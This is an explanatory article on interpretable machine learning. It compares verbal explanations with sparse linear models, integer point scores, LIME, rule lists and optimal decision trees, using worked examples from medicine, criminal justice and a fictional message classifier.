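# Natural-language descriptions and sparse interpretable models as explanations of learned models

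## Three ways to explain a learned model

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs that a computer has fitted to data. Lenders use learned models to score credit applicants, and medical researchers have fitted them to predict which pneumonia patients will die. Each input is a set of features, which are measured properties such as a person's age or whether a letter contains a certain word. Many models combine so many numbers that nobody can follow the calculation. An explanation of such a model is a shorter account, which a person can understand, of what the model does or why it gave a particular output.

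Such accounts come in three main forms. A weighted formula multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

The x's are the values of the m features, the w's are their weights, and w₀ is a fixed starting value. The score rises as features with positive weights grow and falls as features with negative weights grow. If the answer has to be yes or no, a cut-off converts the score into a yes or a no. A rule states conditions and what follows from them, such as "if an applicant has missed two payments and has no savings, the lender refuses the loan." A verbal description states the pattern in ordinary sentences, such as "the lender's model turns down people whose finances look unstable."

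Both loan examples are made up, but they illustrate a real difference. Anyone who applies the rule correctly to the same applicant will get the same answer. With the sentence, a reader has to interpret the wording, and two readers may well disagree about whether a freelance violinist's finances are "unstable". The reader here is the person or language model that applies an explanation to new cases. But the sentence can describe a property that nobody measured as a feature.

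Formulas and rules can be too long to understand. A formula with 5,000 weights is exact, but no person can hold it in mind. Researchers therefore look for sparse models, which use few enough features, rules or non-zero weights for a person to read the whole model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) found that the literature recognised only a few types of model as understandable: linear models (the weighted formula above), rules, and decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, and each path from its root to an end point amounts to one if-then rule.

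### A common root

Ryszard Michalski, a computer scientist who built programs that learn rules from examples, wanted learned rules that could also be read as sentences. In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, Michalski (1983) proposed what he called the comprehensibility postulate, which Craven (1996) quotes in full in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. Under the postulate, the results of machine learning should be symbolic descriptions, similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce from the same observations. Each component should be comprehensible as a single chunk of information and "directly interpretable in natural language", and the description should combine quantities with qualitative concepts.

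Two decades on, Michalski (2004), in *Attributional Calculus*, presented a logic built for this purpose, whose rules translate directly into natural language. Michalski, Kaufman and colleagues (2006), in *Natural Induction and Conceptual Clustering*, show what came out when their program AQ21 applied it to medulloblastoma, a childhood brain tumour. The data covered 46 patients, 20 with tumours that had spread (metastatic) and 26 with tumours that had not. Out of 2,059 gene measurements per patient the team kept ten, and AQ21 found two rules for recognising a metastatic tumour:

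- Gene-1611 is at most 100.9, and Gene-1036 lies between −41.76 and 160.8, and Gene-914 is at most 121.5.
- Gene-1783 is at least 96.6.

Together, the rules pick out all 20 metastatic cases and none of the others. AQ21 learned the rules from these same patients, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well they would work on new patients.

Michalski and colleagues also print the result as an English sentence, which they call a direct translation. It lists the same genes in the same order but replaces the numerical thresholds with labels, so that 100.9 becomes "the threshold T1". It also adds the word "likely", concluding that the cancer is "likely to be metastatic". After listing three conditions, the sentence adds "or the expression of Gene-1783 is above the threshold T5". In English, that "or" can attach to the whole list or only to its last item, and on the second reading a high value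 of Gene-1783 would not be enough by itself. The rules' notation avoids this ambiguity. So even a translation of two short rules, meant to be exact and written by people who knew precisely what the rules were, left some of the interpretation to the reader.

### Data, model, single output

Explanations also differ in what they explain. Suppose a company has an opaque classifier, a learned model that sorts inputs into categories by a calculation nobody can follow. The classifier marks 200 of 1,000 customer messages as urgent.

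A manager might ask three questions about urgent messages and the classifier that marks them. The first is what distinguishes truly urgent messages from the rest, which is a question about the data and could be asked even if there were no classifier. The second is what kinds of message the classifier marks, which is a question about the model's overall behaviour. The third, perhaps after a customer complains, is why the classifier passed over one particular message. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, sort recent research in the same way, into explanations of a dataset, of a whole model ("global") and of one output ("local").

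An answer to one of these questions can be badly wrong as an answer to another. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model from Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. So "asthma lowers the predicted risk" is true of the model, and "asthmatic patients died less often" is true of the data. But a hospital that took the statement about the model as advice on whom to treat first would withdraw the care that had kept those patients alive.

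A further risk of explaining a single output is that people tend to generalise from the explanation. Lipton's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) concluded that most methods then available would at best give explanations that were "locally reliable but globally misleading".

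### The model itself, an imitation, or a later account

Lipton's larger complaint was that papers claimed "interpretability" for their models as if everyone agreed on what the word meant, when Lipton found several different ideas behind it. Lipton observed that people ask for interpretability when an accuracy score leaves out something they care about, such as whether a hiring model stays within the law. They then get either a transparent model, which lets a person see how it works, or a post-hoc explanation, which conveys something useful about the model after the fact but may not show how it works.

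Transparency has three levels in this analysis. A model is simulatable if a person given the input and the model's parameters can work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning on its own, such as the test "diastolic blood pressure over 150" in a decision tree. Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure, for example whether it provably converges to a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by these three properties, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

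By these definitions, no type of model is inherently interpretable. A linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even the weights of a small formula can be misleading. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes features for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Readers can inspect the arithmetic in both cases, but they will still be wrong if they take the weight as a fact about vaccines.

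When a model is small enough to read, it can serve as its own explanation. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, favour this route for high-stakes decisions and describe the usual way to get there. The fitting procedure looks for the model that minimises

average error on the data + C × interpretability penalty

The penalty might be the number of features the model uses, and the constant C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up to use fewer. Researchers disagree about whether using fewer features usually reduces accuracy. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation leaves nothing out.

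A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and offered as its explanation. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents an early example, Trepan, which was designed for neural networks. Trepan feeds inputs to the trained network, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree to reproduce them, including any mistakes. The method needs only these outputs, so it can be applied to any learned model, whatever its internal design. Other surrogates, such as some sparse linear models, imitate the complex model only for inputs close to a particular case.

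People can forget that they are looking at an approximation rather than the model itself. Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica used an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable and, according to Rudin and colleagues, wrongly assumed that race was important in COMPAS itself. They add that the score's actual dependence on race is still unclear, as one would expect while the formula is secret.

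Verbal descriptions are mostly produced after the model has made its decision, and they can fail to reflect how it did so. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose the moves in a game and a second turned the first model's internal state into sentences about strategy. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations given by human players. This training favours text that sounds like a player, whether or not it matches how the first model chose the move. Large language models have since made fluent explanations easy to produce, but Singh and colleagues name hallucination as the foremost problem with them, because the explanations can include false claims about the thing they explain.

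Lipton points out that humans, too, may make a decision by one process and explain it by a quite separate one. Admissions officers, for example, have cited "leadership" to explain choices that in fact tracked race.

### Fidelity, comprehensibility, simulatability, faithfulness

Accuracy compares a model's outputs with the truth. Fidelity compares an explanation's outputs with those of the model it explains. Write b for the opaque model and c for the surrogate, and let both process the same n inputs:

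fidelity = (number of inputs x for which c(x) = b(x)) / n

Guidotti and colleagues measure surrogates this way. The calculation uses the opaque model's answers rather than the correct ones, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats every error of the original. A surrogate can also have high fidelity and be uninformative. In the invented message example, one that marks nothing as urgent agrees with the classifier on 800 of 1,000 messages, a fidelity of 80%. For a verbal description, c is the sentence together with its reader, so the same sentence can have different fidelity when a careful clerk applies it than when a language model does.

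Comprehensibility is how easily people can inspect and understand an explanation. Most researchers have estimated it from size, such as the number of non-zero weights in a formula, the depth of a tree, or the number of conditions in a set of rules. AQ21 adds four points for each "and" and ten for each "or", then picks the candidate with the lowest total among those whose quality is close enough to the best. Guidotti and colleagues rightly call size a rough approximation. The first rule in a long ordered list may decide most cases, and an expert may prefer a larger model to a smaller one. None of the works they surveyed included real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

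*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) traces a more demanding standard to the computer scientist Donald Michie, who in 1988 graded learning programs by three criteria. A program meets the weak criterion if more data makes it more accurate, and the strong one if it also gives its hypotheses in symbolic form. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must teach the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the training data alone. In 2018 Muggleton and colleagues turned this into a measure of how comprehensible a learned definition is to a given population: the average accuracy with which its members classify new cases after studying the definition briefly and then having it taken away. The idea comes from school reading tests, and it applies whether the text is a logic program or a paragraph.

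Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through it by hand. In a broader sense, the simulatability of an explanation is how well it helps a reader predict the model's outputs. This can be measured for a formula, a rule list or a sentence. The reader's predictions are scored against the model's outputs, even when those outputs are wrong.

None of these measures assesses faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model got its answer. Guidotti and colleagues mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies solely by the snow in the background. Suppose that every wolf in the test photographs stands in snow and no husky does. The explanation "it recognises the wolf's face" would then have perfect fidelity, because it would match every output, but it would be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates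 faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In the paper's worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes it.

It is hard to test whether an explanation is faithful when nobody can read the model. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) examined the existing tests for verbal explanations and concluded that they look only at outputs. These tests can detect when a model's answers and explanations are inconsistent, but they cannot show how the model reached its answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a similar concern about a newer technique that puts a model's internal states into words. A description of the model "deciding to soften bad news" is highly plausible but could still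 be unfaithful. The paper calls for a check that could refute the description, such as a prediction of what the model will do when researchers intervene on it. It also cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that provides a useful minimum standard. If a method gives the same explanation after the model's weights are randomised, it explains nothing about the model.

The faithfulness of an explanation is hardly in question when a sparse model makes its own predictions, because the explanation is the calculation. For other explanations, researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness is still an open problem.

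## Sparse linear models and point scores

The company with the opaque message classifier could try to imitate it with a weighted formula short enough to work out by hand. Suppose an analyst arrives at this one, which is as fictional as the classifier:

| Word in the message | Points |
|---|---|
| "refund" | +3 |
| "week" | +2 |
| "thanks" | −2 |

The analyst counts a message as urgent if its points come to 4 or more. Each feature is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not, so the weighted sum is the total of the points for the words present. "I asked for a refund a week ago and nobody has replied" gets 3 + 2 = 5 points and counts as urgent. If the customer had closed with "thanks", the total would have been 3, and the message would not have counted as urgent.

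The score marks 190 of the 1,000 messages, and the classifier marks 160 of those too. Of the other 840 messages, only the score marks 30, only the classifier marks 40, and neither marks 770. The two agree on 160 + 770 = 930 messages, a fidelity of 93%, compared with 80% for a score that marks nothing. But the score misses a fifth of the messages that the classifier marks as urgent, and the three weights don't show what those messages have in common.

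### How a fitting procedure drops features

An analyst can pick three words by hand, but a collection of messages may contain 5,000 different ones. A fitting procedure then has to match the classifier's answers while setting nearly all the weights to exactly zero. Write s for a message's score, including the starting value w₀, and y for the answer to match: +1 for urgent, −1 for not urgent. A common measure of the error on one message is the logistic loss:

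loss = log(1 + e^(−y·s))

The loss is close to zero when the score is far on the correct side of zero, and it grows roughly in proportion to the score's distance from zero on the wrong side. The same model converts a score s into the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996, adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. It minimises

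average loss + γ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

Under this penalty, a weight moves away from zero only if the first small step reduces the average loss by more than γ per unit of weight. The weights of weak features therefore stay at exactly zero, and a larger γ leaves fewer features in the model. Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the squares of the weights instead. The square of a small weight is tiny, so ridge shrinks weights but rarely sets any to exactly zero.

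A more direct approach is to penalise the number of features:

average loss + C₀ × (number of non-zero weights)

An objective that counts nonzero weights is much harder to minimise than the lasso objective. The lasso objective is convex, so a computer can reach its lowest value by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce it. The count rises by one when a weight leaves zero and then stays the same however large the weight becomes, so small adjustments do not reveal which features to drop. In the worst case the computer has to compare subsets of features, and 30 features already have more than a billion subsets. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

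The lasso is convenient, but its penalty also shrinks the nonzero weights towards zero. A very sparse model needs a large γ, which distorts these weights most. Rudin and colleagues warn that lasso solutions get worse as they get sparser. Refitting the selected features without the penalty undoes the shrinkage, but it cannot correct a bad selection.

### Whole-number points

People used point scores long before computers fitted them. The sociologist Ernest Burgess published one for parole violations in 1928, and doctors still use scores that a panel of experts agreed on. Other scores began as regression models whose weights somebody rounded to whole numbers. Rounding can discard useful information. Rudin and colleagues describe a model with weights of 5.3 and 6.1 followed by a long series of small ones, such as 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25. After rounding, only the 5 and the 6 remain, even if the small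 weights together carried a lot of information.

Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, search for whole numbers from the start. Their method, SLIM, minimises

share of training examples misclassified + C₀ × (number of non-zero weights) + ε × (sum of absolute weights)

over whole-number weights, for instance from −10 to 10. The constant ε is so small that it only breaks ties: if two scores make equally many errors with equally many features, SLIM returns the one with smaller points. C₀ has a plain meaning too. At C₀ = 0.01, SLIM drops any feature that adds less than one percentage point to accuracy on the training data.

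SLIM passes this problem to CPLEX, a commercial solver for problems whose unknowns must be whole numbers. One yes-or-no variable per training example records whether the score gets it wrong, and one per feature records whether the score uses it. The solver splits the possible weights into groups, calculates a limit on how good any score in a group could be, and discards the groups that cannot beat the best score so far. When no groups are left, it has proved that no better score exists. The yes-or-no variables also make it easy to impose conditions, such as capping false alarms by limiting the sum of the error variables for healthy patients.

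Doctors at the Massachusetts General Hospital sleep laboratory set three conditions for a score that screens for obstructive sleep apnea. It could raise false alarms for at most 20% of people without the condition, it could use at most five features, and no weight could contradict established medical knowledge. From the records of 1,922 patients, with 33 yes-or-no features each, SLIM produced this score, which predicts apnea when the total is above 1:

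| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | +4 |
| High blood pressure | +4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | +2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | +2 |
| Female | −6 |

Ustun and Rudin tested SLIM by repeatedly fitting it to nine tenths of the patients and checking it on the rest. It caught 61.4% of apnea cases, with false alarms for 20.9% of the other patients. The 20% cap applied to the data used for fitting, so the rate could be slightly higher for new patients. The best lasso model that met the conditions caught only 29.3% of cases, but it also raised fewer false alarms (8.6%), so comparing the number of features needed to catch the same share of cases is fairer. The lasso needed at least eight to catch as many as SLIM did with five. Ridge regression used 30 features and caught 66.0% of cases, 4.6 percentage points more than SLIM, with false alarms at 20.6%.

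The doctors also put the score into words. For a man, they would predict apnea if he was 60 or over, had high blood pressure or had a body mass index of at least 30. For a woman, they would predict it if her body mass index was at least 40 and she either had high blood pressure or was 60 or over. The rule for women is incomplete. A woman of 65 with high blood pressure gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points, which is above the threshold of 1 whatever her weight, but anyone following the published sentence would miss her unless her body mass index was at least 40.

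### Scores that give a probability

Doctors often need a probability instead of a yes or no. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) introduced RiskSLIM, which keeps the whole-number weights and the penalty on the number of weights but replaces the error rate with the logistic loss. That loss is curved, and integer solvers work best with linear functions, so RiskSLIM approximates the curve from below with tangents. At each candidate set of whole-number weights, it calculates the true loss and adds another tangent there. The tangents never rise above the true loss, so no score can beat the best value under the approximation. If the best score found so far reaches that value, it is provably optimal.

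The simplest form of this procedure solves a complete integer problem before adding each tangent. On an artificial problem with 20 features, it stalled after 85 tangents and still had a poor score after six hours. RiskSLIM adds the tangents during a single branching search and found the optimal score in 234 minutes. But with five features and 20 minutes per dataset, it proved optimality on only two of six public datasets. On a spam dataset, the gap between its best score and the limit was still 27.8%.

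Intensive care units use one RiskSLIM score, 2HELPS2B, to estimate the risk that a patient will have a seizure in the next 24 hours. It came from 5,427 recordings of brain activity (electroencephalograms, or EEGs) from 41 hospitals, with 87 candidate features. Five items, including an earlier seizure, earn one point each, and brief rhythmic discharges earn two. The risk then follows from the total:

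risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points))

The predicted risk of a seizure is 12% for one point, 27% for two and 50% for three. In cross-validation the score had an AUC of 0.819. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have a seizure has a higher score than one who does not, so guessing would give 0.5.

The doctors then asked for a version with at most four features and several further restrictions. The best model from RiskSLIM had an AUC of 0.801, while the best from rounding reached only about 0.75. Someone who had tried only rounding could easily have concluded that the restrictions were too tight. An ordinary regression model with 26 features and unrounded weights reached 0.845, so keeping the model short lowered the AUC by roughly 0.04.

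Rounding can also make predicted probabilities much less accurate while barely changing how people are ranked. On data about 22,530 people released from prison, a rounded five-feature score had an AUC of 0.692 for predicting rearrest, compared with 0.699 for RiskSLIM. But the rounded score's predicted probabilities were off by 24.2 percentage points on average, while RiskSLIM's were off by 2.4.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh and colleagues (2020) tested 2HELPS2B on an independent cohort in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, and later studies applied it to other kinds of recording. A 2025 review, *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care*, describes a study of 240 patients in which the AUC was 0.85 on rapid EEGs and 0.89 on conventional ones. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues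 (2025) used 670 short routine recordings from one hospital in Taiwan and found an AUC of 0.881 for seizures within 24 hours. No seizures followed recordings with a score of 0, and seizures followed 26 of the 218 recordings with a score of 1, or 12%, as the formula predicts.

That is a good result for a score a doctor can add up at the bedside. However, the hospital had no continuous monitoring, so staff may have missed seizures without visible convulsions. Also, in 79 of the 86 cases where a seizure followed, the patient had already had one, so that single item may account for much of the score's success.

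Methods for building point scores have also become faster. *FasterRisk* (2022) first finds a varied pool of sparse models with unrounded weights, then tries different multipliers on the weights before rounding them. It gives experts a collection of good scores to choose from within minutes.

### LIME: a sparse model around one input

Every score so far applies to all inputs. The best-known method for fitting a surrogate around a single input is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. To explain one message, LIME makes many copies with randomly chosen words deleted and runs the opaque classifier on each. It then fits a linear model with only a few words, minimising

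sum over all copies of closeness × (classifier's output − linear model's output)²

Copies that keep more of the original words count as closer to the original text. The user sees the remaining words with their weights, for example "refund" +0.4 and "week" +0.3.

The fit can be poor when the output depends on a combination of words. For example, a classifier might mark a message as urgent if it contains exactly one of the words "not" and "urgent". It would mark "the boiler is not working" and "this is urgent", but not "this is not urgent". For that last message, LIME fits a linear model to four kinds of copy: with both words, with only "not", with only "urgent", and with neither. If all four kinds count equally, the best weight for each word is zero, although the two words alone decide the output. If the copies with neither word count for almost nothing, both weights are close to −1, which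 correctly shows that deleting either word would make the message urgent. The explanation therefore depends on a setting for how quickly a copy's influence falls as it becomes less similar to the original message, and the classifier does not determine that setting.

LIME samples the shortened versions at random, typically a few thousand of the more than a billion billion possible for a 60-word message, so two runs on the same message can rank different words highest. A narrower neighbourhood makes this worse because fewer copies count, while a wider one gives steadier weights but averages over texts less like the original. Many of the copies are also not sentences anyone would write, and the classifier's output on them may have little to do with how it handles real messages.

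### Short explanations of models that are not sparse

A large weight in a LIME explanation does not mean that changing the feature would change the decision. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, measure that directly. Their sparse explanation value (SEV) compares a person with a reference, such as someone with typical values for people who get the opposite decision. It comes in two versions:

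- SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the person's features that must change to the reference values to reverse the decision.
- SEV⁺ starts from the reference and is the smallest number of features that must take the person's values to produce the person's decision.

In the paper's loan example, the applicant rents, has a high-school education and wants more than $10,000, and the model predicts high risk. The reference has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a loan of $5,000 to $10,000. SEV⁺ is 1 because giving the reference the larger loan is enough to make it high-risk. SEV⁻ is 2 because making the applicant low-risk takes two changes, a smaller loan plus either the mortgage or the degree. The computer finds these numbers by trying all single changes, then all pairs, and so on.

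On a German credit dataset, neural networks and other models using up to 20 features had an average SEV⁻ below 2. On US census data, a lasso-type model with 88% of its weights at zero had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95. Sun and colleagues then trained a linear model with SEV⁺ as part of the objective. None of its weights were zero, yet every SEV⁺ was 1, so single decisions can have one-feature explanations even when nobody could read the whole model.

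They also compared SEV⁻ with LIME and SHAP, another method that gives each feature a share of one output. The model was a large set of decision trees trained on COMPAS data with seven features. Reversing a decision by changing features to their reference values in LIME's or SHAP's order of importance took about half the features on average, and SEV⁻ needed fewer. This test favours SEV⁻, which looks for the smallest set of changes that reverses the decision, but it does show that a ranking by weight is a poor guide to what would reverse a decision.

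Anyone can verify an SEV explanation by running the model on the changed input and checking that the decision reverses. But the explanation covers only that change and gives no general rule for the next applicant. Some changes are also impossible in practice, because altering one feature would alter others. The choice of reference can also hide odd behaviour in the model. Sun and colleagues mock a rival method for suggesting that a defendant's predicted label would become "won't reoffend" if the number of juvenile crimes rose from one to five. This is absurd as advice, but it is true of the model, and an auditor would want to know it.

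### What the weights do not mean

The points in a score have to be read together with its cut-off. In the analyst's message score, "refund" has 3 points and "week" has 2, but "refund" is no more important than "week", because a message reaches the cut-off of 4 only if it contains both words and not "thanks". Cutting "refund" to 2 points would not change any decision, and SLIM's tie-break would have favoured the smaller number. Overlapping features also need care, because their points add up. In the apnea score, a body mass index of 42 earns 4 points, not 2, because both rows apply.

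Correlated features make the weights harder to interpret. Suppose "refund" and "money" always occur together. Weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5 then give identical scores for every message. The lasso penalty is the same for all three, and a penalty on the number of features rules out only the last. A reader who finds no weight for "money" may conclude that it is unrelated to urgency, when it was left out only because "refund" provides the same information. In the sleep data, the lasso model that met the doctors' conditions used snoring and SLIM's score did not, but this omission is no evidence that snoring is unrelated to apnea.

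The size of a weight also depends on the feature's unit. A credit model that adds 0.12 for each year of age would add 0.01 for each month, though age matters just as much. With the lasso, the unit can also affect which features the model keeps, because smaller weights are penalized less. Analysts therefore usually rescale all features before fitting. A weight may then refer to one standard deviation instead of one year, and a reader who does not know this will misjudge its size. Yes-or-no features avoid the problem, which is one reason point scores use them.

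Finally, a feature can have a weight without causing the outcome. Deleting "thanks" from a message may raise its score by two points, but it does not make the customer's problem more urgent. Because the score is a surrogate for the opaque classifier, the deletion may not change the classifier's output at all. A reader may also learn little from a weight's sign, even when it agrees with medical knowledge. High blood pressure raises the apnea score, as a doctor would expect, but the doctors had ruled out a negative weight before SLIM was fitted to any data.

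## Decision lists, rule sets and small trees

The analyst could also imitate the message classifier with if-then rules:

1. If the message contains "thanks", it is not urgent.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "refund" and "week", it is urgent.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "cancel", it is urgent.
4. Otherwise, it is not urgent.

Without the "cancel" rule, this list marks the same messages as the three-word point score. The "cancel" rule marks another 15 messages, 12 of which the classifier also marks. The full list therefore marks 205 messages, including 33 that the classifier doesn't mark, and misses 28 that it does. It agrees with the classifier on 939 of the 1,000 messages, compared with 930 for the score.

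A point score could match the longer list, but the analyst would have to change an existing row as well as add a new one. If "cancel" gets 4 points, which is enough on its own to make a message urgent, "thanks" has to drop from −2 points to −6. Otherwise a message with all four words would count as urgent. In the list, the analyst can add the new rule just before the default without changing the others.

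### Converting one form into another

In a decision list, the first rule that applies determines the output, and a default at the end covers the remaining cases. Rivest (1987) introduced decision lists in *Learning Decision Lists* and suggested thinking of them as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first. Here "thanks" is an exception to the rule about late refunds.

The rules in a rule set have no order. In the simplest kind, every rule gives the same answer, such as "urgent", and an input gets that answer if at least one rule applies.

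In a decision tree, which branches at each test, every path from the root to an end point, or leaf, is already an if-then rule. Only one path can apply to any input, so the order of these rules makes no difference. A rule set becomes a decision list if one puts its rules in any order and adds a default. Going from a list to a set takes more care, because each rule also needs the condition that no earlier rule applied. The message list becomes this set:

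- A message is urgent if it contains "refund" and "week" and does not contain "thanks".
- A message is urgent if it contains "cancel" and does not contain "thanks".

Strictly, the second rule should also exclude messages with both "refund" and "week". But those messages are urgent anyway, so the analyst can leave that condition out.

The size of a tree depends on the order of its tests. A tree that tests for "thanks", "refund", "week" and "cancel" in that order needs six leaves, because the test for "cancel" appears on two branches. Testing for "cancel" straight after "thanks" reduces the number to five.

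Rivest proved that decision lists with up to k conditions per rule can express everything that trees of depth k or rule sets with up to k conditions per rule can. They can also express some functions that neither of the other two can. For example, this list classifies messages using one condition per rule: "thanks" means not urgent, otherwise "cancel" means urgent, otherwise "refund" means urgent, and everything else is not urgent. A set of rules for "urgent" needs two conditions per rule to do the same, such as "cancel" and no "thanks". A set of rules for "not urgent" also needs a two-condition rule, for messages with neither "cancel" nor "refund". Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a false claim in one of Rivest's proofs, but they proved a stronger theorem that implies his result.

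### From perfect rules to short ones

Rivest also gave a simple algorithm for learning a list. It finds any rule that makes no mistakes on the training examples, adds it to the list, removes the examples it covers and repeats. An early choice cannot block a later one, because any list that fits all the examples also fits the ones that remain. So if a list that fits all the examples exists within the limit on conditions, the algorithm finds one.

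Real data rarely allow a perfect list, and this algorithm would reject the "cancel" rule because the rule misclassifies 3 of the 15 messages it covers. The algorithm also doesn't look for a short list. Rivest noted that finding the shortest perfect list is NP-hard.

The best-known tree learners, such as CART from the 1980s, tolerate errors but are greedy. They pick the test that looks best at the top of the tree, do the same within each branch, and then prune the result, but they don't go back to replace a bad early test. Rudin and colleagues show that this can produce a larger, less accurate tree, using Monk 2, a standard test dataset. CART grew a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4% of new cases correctly. GOSDT, which searches for the best tree overall, produced one with nine leaves that classified 73.2% correctly.

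Methods of the second kind typically minimise

share of training examples misclassified + λ × (number of rules or leaves)

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule, just as C₀ is the penalty for each feature in SLIM. With λ = 0.01, the message list without "cancel" has two rules besides the default and disagrees with the classifier on 70 messages, so its total is 0.070 + 0.020 = 0.090. Adding "cancel" makes the total 0.061 + 0.030 = 0.091, which is worse. The rule gets 12 messages right and 3 wrong, a net gain of 9, but it would need a net gain of more than 10 to lower the total. With λ = 0.005, the totals are 0.080 without the rule and 0.076 with it, so the rule stays, and whether the explanation mentions customers who want to cancel therefore depends on the analyst's choice of λ.

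### Branch-and-bound: proving that a list is the best

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that minimises this objective for decision lists. It starts from a pool of candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", which another program has collected because they apply to enough examples. CORELS chooses which candidates to use and in what order. Each rule predicts the majority outcome among the examples that match it and no earlier rule.

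For one dataset the pool held about 122 candidates. That already allows about 25 billion different ordered lists of five rules, so CORELS, like SLIM's solver, rules out whole groups of lists at once. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, and calculates for each unfinished list

lower bound = share of examples misclassified by the rules so far + λ × (number of rules so far)

CORELS searches for the rule list with the lowest total of training errors plus a penalty for each rule. Later rules cannot change an answer that an earlier rule has already given, so adding rules to an unfinished list can only raise its total so far. If that total is already as high as that of the best finished list, CORELS discards the unfinished list and every list that begins with it.

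Suppose λ is 0.005 and the best message list so far has a total of 0.076. CORELS then considers lists that begin "if the message contains 'please', it is not urgent". If "please" occurs in 400 messages and the classifier marks 90 of them urgent, the lower bound for these lists is 0.090 + 0.005 = 0.095. This is above 0.076, so no list that starts this way can be the best, whatever its later rules are, and CORELS can drop all of them after one calculation.

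The search can also discard any list containing a rule that correctly decides less than a share λ of the examples, because the list would be better without that rule. Two unfinished lists with the same conditions in a different order leave the same examples undecided, so the search only needs to extend the more accurate one. Without this shortcut, Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a realistic size. CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

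The dataset with 122 candidates covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial. One optimal list predicts a new criminal charge within two years in three cases:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

Everyone else gets the prediction "no". Lists like this were about as accurate as COMPAS itself, which is a strong argument against using a secret formula for this purpose. The proof of optimality covers only the training data, the chosen λ and the candidates in the pool. It does not rule out a better list with different age bands or guarantee accuracy for new people. Angelino and colleagues warn against using such lists to make policy, because the rules predict outcomes without identifying causes.

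### Other goals for lists and sets

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, had earlier treated the choice of a list as a question of probability. The analyst states in advance roughly how many rules the list should have and how many conditions per rule. Bayesian Rule Lists, their method, turns these expectations into a prior probability for every possible list, and then uses

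probability of the list given the data ∝ probability of the data given the list × prior probability of the list

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of a fit term and a size term, much like the objective above. The method explores lists by randomly moving, adding or removing one rule at a time, visiting more probable lists more often. It produces a range of plausible lists but cannot prove that any of them is the best.

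Each rule in such a list gives a probability. For passengers on the Titanic, one list reads:

| Rule | Probability of survival |
|---|---|
| If male and adult | 21% |
| Otherwise, if in third class | 44% |
| Otherwise, if in first class | 96% |
| Otherwise | 88% |

With the settings Letham and colleagues used, a rule's estimated probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of examples the rule decides and s is the number of those that have the outcome. The "cancel" rule would get 13/17, or 76%. They also applied the method to data on 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, using 4,148 possible features. The resulting list predicted strokes more accurately than CHADS₂, a point score that doctors were using.

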